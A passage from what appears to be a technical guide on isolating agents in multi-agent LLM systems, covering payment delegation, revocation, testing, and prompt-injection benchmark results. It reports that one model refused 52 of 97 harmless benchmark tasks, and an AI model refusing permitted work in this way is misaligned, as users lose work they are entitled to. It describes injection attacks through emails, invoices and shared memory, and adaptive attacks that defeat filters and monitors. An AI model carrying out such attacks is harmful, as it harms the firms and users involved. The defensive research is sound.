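The planner has no payment tool, so it can pass the permission on but cannot use it. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, express the narrowing as an intersection. If Cⱼ is the set of operations allowed at hop j, the authority D of the last agent satisfies

D ⊆ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ C₃.

The payment company's agent therefore cannot pay £950 or pay Supplier 7, even though the owner's original permission covered both. Each request must also rely on a single path. If another path allows a payment of £5,000 to Supplier 7, the agent cannot combine the two permissions to pay £5,000 to Supplier 12.

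The payment company's harness needs no model to check the request before accepting it. It verifies the signature, the named recipient, the time limit and the limits added at each hop, and confirms that nobody has used the permission already. Then it applies its own rules, for example that Supplier 12's account must match the one the firm registered.

Now suppose the firm owes £900 but the supplier's invoice says £9,000. The amount passes the harness's checks, and the third hop authorises a payment of £9,000. Every signature is genuine, each permission is narrower than the one before it, and the total is below £10,000. The payment company can establish that the firm's payment agent made the request, but not that the firm owes £9,000.

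Surapani and colleagues explain this by separating two graphs. The delegation graph records who gave authority to whom, and here it runs from the owner through the planner and the payment agent to the payment company. The provenance graph records where content came from, and here it traces the amount to the supplier's email. Checking the delegation graph alone reveals nothing wrong, so the decision needs both graphs, which is why the harness has to keep the supplier in the payment's list of authors. Even then, the firm's rules allow a supplier to prompt payments to himself, so only a comparison with an order or a delivery note would reveal the overcharge.

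Replies need the same caution. Suppose the payment company's agent responds that Supplier 12's account has closed and gives a new number. The signature proves which company sent the message, but the agent may be repeating a number that a stranger typed into the company's website. Similarly, signed invoices from suppliers' own agents would make it much harder to forge a sender's address, but a hijacked agent could still sign a false invoice.

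### When an agent in the chain is compromised

A permission can also become unsafe after the firm has issued it. For example, an administrator may discover at noon that someone has taken over the planner, while the payment agent still holds a token valid until one o'clock. The token is genuine and has not expired, so a service that checks only the token will accept it.

Khan and Syed therefore distinguish the authority an agent has received from the authority it may currently exercise. At time t, the second is

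E(t) = D ∩ B(t) ∩ K(t),

where B(t) contains the operations allowed in the current state of that branch of the work, and K(t) contains those allowed given what is known about the agent and the agents above it. A branch can be in normal, restricted or "jail" mode, the last permitting only a few low-risk operations or none. If the payment agent may make payments and look up their status, D contains both operations. After the report about the planner, E might contain only the status lookup. Nobody has to reissue the token, and E can never grow beyond D.

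Warnings go in both directions. If the payment company's agent reports that it has read malicious content, the firm's harness can reconsider any work that depends on that agent's replies, while unrelated work continues. If a required report is missing or out of date, the default is to refuse the request.

The design only determines what happens after a warning, so it depends on somebody noticing the compromise. An inflated invoice would not normally trigger a warning. The design also assumes that the delegation records and the code that makes the decision are intact. Khan and Syed support their model with worked examples, but they leave open how much overhead the checks add and how late or mistaken warnings would affect the system. An attacker who could cause false warnings might be able to stop the firm from paying anyone.

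Between companies, it is also hard to warn the other side in time that a permission has been withdrawn. Surapani and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems, along with who may vouch for another company's agent and who is liable when a chain of agents causes harm. A short time limit at least limits the delay. In the example, the payment company might act on a withdrawn permission for up to an hour.

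For the bookkeeping assistant, the seventh design step closes the joins that its tool lists and permission table do not cover:

| Join | What the firm's harness enforces |
|---|---|
| Assignments | The harness attaches the authors of every part; text from a report never counts as the owner's request |
| Files | Each agent has its own storage; tool lists and settings are read-only to all agents, and an administrator changes them outside the assistant |
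| Memory | Mail readers and payment agents start with none; the planner's memory holds only the owner's requests |
| Requests to the payment company | A signature, the company's name, one supplier, one amount and a one-hour limit |
| Replies from the payment company | "Paid" or "refused", with a reference number that the harness stores and no model reads |

The firm can inspect its own harness to confirm that it enforces these rules, but it cannot inspect the payment company's. If that company skips its checks, its agent could pay the wrong amount even if its permission is narrow. The firm should therefore compare each payment on its bank statement with the permission it issued, using ordinary software that no agent can alter.

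## Testing whether the isolation holds

The bookkeeping assistant now has rules about tools, message fields, senders, permissions and files. Before relying on them, the firm should find out whether the running system enforces them, and what an attacker can still do if it does. A test can proceed in four stages:

1. Check by inspection that the harness refuses every forbidden call.
2. Replace the quarantined agent with a program that outputs whatever an attacker would choose.
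3. Attack every permitted channel, using people or software that know the design and learn from failed attempts.
4. Measure how much legitimate work the system finishes with exactly the same settings.

The first two stages do not depend on how well a model behaves, so they are easy to repeat, and a model's caution cannot mask a security flaw in the harness.

### Tests that do not depend on a model

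The assistant has four agents and five tools (reading the inbox, storing a report, assigning tasks, paying a supplier and editing supplier records), which makes 20 agent-tool pairs, of which the lists permit five. A script can submit the other 15 calls directly to the harness, which must refuse them all. If the check uses only the agent's identity and the tool's name, one test per pair is enough, whereas testing whether a model refuses would take many runs. Someone also has to read the code for routes that bypass the check, because no list of calls will reveal them.

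In the second stage, a script replaces the mail reader and tries values on both sides of each limit. The harness should reject a supplier who is not on file, an amount of 1,000,001 pence, and a supplier other than the verified sender. It will accept an invoice for 1,000,000 pence (£10,000), so one dishonest invoice can use up the owner's whole weekly total. The rules allow this, but the owner may want to lower the limit.

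Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, propose measuring whether an agent is deceived separately from whether the system takes a harmful action. They attacked a pipeline of four agents (a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor) through poisoned shared memory and through a forged approval in a retrieved document. Their Judgment Bypass Rate measures how often the attacked agent is compromised, regardless of what the system finally does. If that rate is high and no forbidden action follows, the authorisation code is blocking those actions. If the rate is low and no forbidden action follows, the safety may come from the model's own resistance to the attack, which could disappear when the firm changes the model.

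### Checking every sequence in a model of the rules

Testing single calls does not show what a sequence of permitted steps can do. SLED, one of the two evaluators in *Conflux*, explores such sequences in a finite model of a defence. The tester declares the model's principals, permissions, data, tools and rules. No language model runs; wherever an agent would propose an action, SLED tries every well-formed proposal that the interface allows. It stops when it has run out of states to explore, reached a chosen depth, found a sequence that breaks a rule, or failed to evaluate the model. Only the first outcome means that SLED checked the whole declared model and found no violation.

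The model has to include the code that later steps will run. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt built 20 tasks, 12 of which depended on nested executions. SLED could classify those 12 only when the model included the nested code. It then found an unsafe branch in five of them, where the researchers had planted a bug.

The number of sequences grows quickly. One environment with 10 principals, 5 inputs and 8 actions produced about 53 million complete sequences at a depth of three. Of 12 generated environments, only three finished at that depth, and all three ran out of time at a depth of four. When a run stops early, the sequences it has not checked may still be unsafe.

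SLED-V, the other evaluator, takes the rules as data in a formal notation and uses automated solvers to check their properties. A property can hold trivially, for example because the model leaves no way to break it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt therefore weaken one rule at a time and check whether the property then fails. If it never does, the original result is no evidence that the rules enforce anything. Their reference model for this check has only one principal, one action and one permission.

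Neither evaluator examines the program that runs. Suppose that in the declared model the harness copies the list of authors to every new agent, but the code drops it. SLED could report no violation, and a stranger's invoice would still go through. The firm would need both the scripted tests and a reviewer to compare the model with the code.

### What the standard benchmarks cover

Designers usually report results on shared benchmarks, which test something narrower than isolation:

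| Benchmark | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent finishes the user's task, and whether it obeys instructions planted in tool results | Messages between agents; attacks designed for the defence |
| InjecAgent | Whether an agent uses a tool for the attacker, to steal data or cause direct harm | Messages between agents; whether the agent finishes the user's task |
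| LLMail-Inject | Whether a planted email makes an email assistant send an unauthorised message | Messages between agents; every other harmful tool |

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals in four suites, and it pairs each task with every goal in the same suite, which gives 40 × 14 + 16 × 9 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 = 949 cases. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites an edition with 629 cases, which would be the total if the office suite, with its 40 tasks, had 6 attacker goals instead of 14. Two success rates reported on AgentDojo may therefore refer to different sets of attacks.

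Attacks in a benchmark can also all fail because the agent never tried to do anything consequential. Narisetty and colleagues ran office tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and no attack succeeded even without a defence, so those tasks could not show whether a defence helped. In the run they examined, the model read the planted instruction, ignored it and answered the user's question about a calendar.

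Testers may also evaluate a simplified version of a design. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a "CaMeL-style" gate on five models, with 200 combinations of attack and task in each condition, and found no measurable gain in security. The gate kept CaMeL's idea of a policy fixed in advance by the user's request, but left out its interpreter and its quarantined model. *INFUSE* restricts its finding to such adaptations for command-line agents. The finding is evidence against adding a gate to an otherwise undivided agent, but the experiment did not test role isolation.

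### Benchmarks with several agents

*When Child Inherits* (2026) observes that earlier benchmarks measure whether an attacker can hijack one agent, not how the injection then spreads to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo to measure that spread. It divides each AgentDojo suite's tools among two to four specialised agents and adds an orchestrator. The banking suite, for example, has separate agents for transactions, files and account details. Dividing the tools did not make the tasks harder, since undefended systems finished 71.7 per cent of them on average, compared with 71.0 per cent on the original benchmark.

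| Model | Harmless tasks finished, no defence | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL in each agent | Attack success, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

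The percentages for CaMeL in each agent correspond to nine successful attacks. All nine were cases of boundary laundering between agents, which is good evidence about the cause despite the small number.

MultiAgentDojo reuses AgentDojo's attacks, which weren't designed to exploit messages between agents. The benchmark also covers only a hierarchy of agents, not peers or broadcasts, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it with CaMeL's security policies switched off. Paul and Nandy aimed attacks at messages and revised the ones that failed, but their agents ran on models from 2024. A designer who wants to test messages between agents thoroughly will have to write some of the attacks.

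### Attackers who know the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) raises the most serious doubt about testing with fixed attacks. The researchers attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero, using methods that revise each attempt based on the last. Some methods were automatic, and over 500 people also took part in an online competition.

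| Kind of defence | How it works | Attack success against each defence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks or repeats trusted text, or adds an optimised prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training | Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Filtering | Has a separate model screen inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, above 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
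| Secret knowledge | Runs a check that the attacker supposedly does not know about | MELON, 95%; Data Sentinel, bypassed in every case |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address users who misuse a model, while most of the other defences address prompt injection. The tests differed, so the success rates cannot be used to rank the defences. Even so, adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Against MELON, attackers succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowing the defence and 95 per cent once they knew how it worked. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, and the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

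None of the 12 defences was role-isolated, so the results do not show that isolation fails. But they are strong evidence against relying on a model's judgement in any part of an isolated design. Twin Agent's screening model, for instance, is the kind of filter that failed.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have mostly used fixed attacks to test defences outside the model. They tried an adaptive attack on one such defence, Progent, which checks each tool call against rules but lets a language model revise the rules as results arrive. The attack presented the harmful action as routine and already approved, to persuade this model to permit it. On Qwen2.5-7B, standard attacks succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time.

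An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is probably weak. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. Their results varied little over three runs, but every run used the same attacks with the model's randomness turned down, so the results do not show how other attacks would fare. They also work for a company that builds tools on this kind of defence, although they are frank about the test's limits.

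Hu and colleagues' attack on Twin Agent is a better example of the third stage, because it targets the permitted channel of a role-isolated design. An automated attacker revised each hint over 100 rounds, with access to both the privileged agent's response and the screening model's verdict. None of the final 20 hints worked in single-step tests, so testing only single steps would have missed all 11 failures that occurred over whole bug-fixing runs. The attacker optimised hints only for single steps because of cost, so one that planned across a whole run might do better.

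### How much the model resists by itself

A low attack success rate may come from the model rather than the isolation, so a tester needs the rate for the same model without the defence. Developers publish some of these figures. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, under adaptive attacks in coding environments. The attack success rate was 4.7 per cent with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with 100.

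If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38 per cent of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed 99 per cent of the time. The reported figures rise more slowly, which suggests that some cases resist repeated attacks while others fail within a few attempts. An attacker with 100 attempts still succeeded more often than not. The reported figures do not cover the newest models, which may be more or less resistant.

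GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 resisted nearly all attacks in MultiAgentDojo without added defenses. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's attack success rate of zero may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also had a low attack success rate, but it finished so few harmless tasks that it may have been unable to carry out the attackers' instructions.

The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the test. Undefended GPT-5.2 carried out nearly all the attacks in Hu and colleagues' bug-fixing test but only a tenth of those in DecodingTrust-Agent. Cheng and Tsao measured a low attack success rate for undefended gpt-5-mini, but they used old attacks that LLMail-Inject participants had written against Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o mini. An attacker who could practise on gpt-5-mini would presumably do better.

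### What a zero is worth

Suppose n independent attacks all fail. The 95 per cent upper bound on the true success rate is the value of p for which a run of n failures would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Test with no successful attacks | Attempts | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL in each agent, against an attack on a private database | 5 | 45% |
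| Reruns of the 11 failures of Twin Agent | 55 | 5.3% |
| Cheng and Tsao's full pipeline | 649 | 0.46% |
| Multi-CaMeL, for each model | 949 | 0.32% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues give 0.4 per cent for the last row because they use a two-sided interval. Even at a success rate of 0.46 per cent, there would be a 37 per cent chance that at least one of 100 independent emails succeeds.

The bound also assumes that the attacks are independent samples of what the firm will face. Cheng and Tsao removed exact duplicates, but participants in a challenge tend to submit many variations of one idea. If the 649 attacks represented only 60 ideas, and all versions of an idea succeeded or failed together, the bound would be about 4.9 per cent. The absence of successful attacks provides no bound for a different kind of attack, such as one written to survive the summary.

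Small differences between defences may also be due to chance. Splitting the agent left two of 649 attacks successful, and adding the JSON format left none. If the format made no difference, each of the two changed results would be equally likely to favour either version, and both would favour the format one time in four. The comparison is therefore far too weak to show that the format helped. Bringing the probability of such a one-sided result below 5 per cent would take at least five changed results, all favouring the format.

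Cheng and Tsao also divide the two successes by the original pool of 22,899 attacks, which gives a rate of 0.009 per cent. This rate assumes that the 22,250 attacks that failed against the single agent would also have failed against the divided system, but they did not test this.

### Counting finished work, false alarms and approvals

Separate rates for finished tasks and successful attacks don't show how often both happen in the same run. If an agent finishes 60 of 100 attacked tasks and the attacker succeeds in 40, anywhere from 20 to 60 runs could have a finished task and no successful attack. Secure utility is the share of attacked runs with that outcome. The tester should report it alongside the share of tasks the agent finishes when it is not under attack.

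The choice of tasks also affects the results. Peters-Gill and colleagues excluded 29 tasks that nobody could complete as written from AssetOpsBench, a multi-agent benchmark of professional tasks. On the remaining 112, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the first reduction was 13.4 points and the second was 0.85.

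Tests of isolation should count refusals separately. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of MultiAgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Yet its success rate of 69.1 per cent means it finished 67. Either at least 22 tasks were counted as both refused and finished, or the refusals come from a different configuration. A score sheet with one outcome for each run would resolve the discrepancy.

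A detector raises far more false alarms per real attack in service than in a balanced test, because attacks are rarer in service. Safin and colleagues added an observer that cut the false-positive rate for detecting hijacked agents from 49 to 7 per cent. If a detector with the lower rate checked every email and caught every attack, and one email in 1,000 was hostile, it would flag about 70 harmless emails for each real attack. The firm should therefore count alarms per week of ordinary work as well as measuring the false-positive rate in the test.

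Approvals are harder to score because the result depends on a user the tester has to simulate. In an invented example, 80 of 100 harmless tasks finish without needing approval, 15 need it and 5 fail. Of 100 attacks, 30 would succeed if the user approved them, and the harness blocks the rest.

| Simulated user | Harmless tasks finished | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 80% | 0% |
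| Always approves | 95% | 30% |
| Approves every harmless task and refuses every attack | 95% | 0% |

The last row requires a user who never makes a mistake, but a tester can produce it accidentally by simulating approval in the experiment with genuine requests and refusal in the one with hostile requests. A user who approves a share g of genuine requests and a share f of hostile ones finishes 80 + 15g per cent of the tasks and lets through 30f per cent of the attacks. The first two rows give the limits of these percentages, and estimating g and f requires a test with real people.

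Kim and colleagues count any PFI alert as a blocked attack, which assumes that the user always refuses. Progent's developers instead simulated a user who approved everything, according to Narisetty and colleagues. Attack success stayed between about 0.5 and 4.2 per cent, which is a better measure of the rules themselves because the simulated user blocked nothing.

For the bookkeeping assistant, the eighth design step is a test plan:

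| Stage | What the firm tries | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls | All 15 forbidden pairs of agent and tool, before and after a restart | Any call that the harness executes |
| Hostile mail reader | Values inside and outside every limit | Any invalid value that gets through, and the largest loss the rules allow |
| Adaptive attacks | Forged senders, inflated invoices, persuasive requests to change an account, false replies from the payment company | Attempts and successes for each channel |
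| Ordinary work | A month of past invoices, with the same models and limits | Correct payments, wrongful refusals, and approval prompts under both simulated users |

The first two stages can run automatically after every change to the harness or its settings. The last two need to be rerun when the model changes, since a new model may respond differently to the same attacks and invoices.
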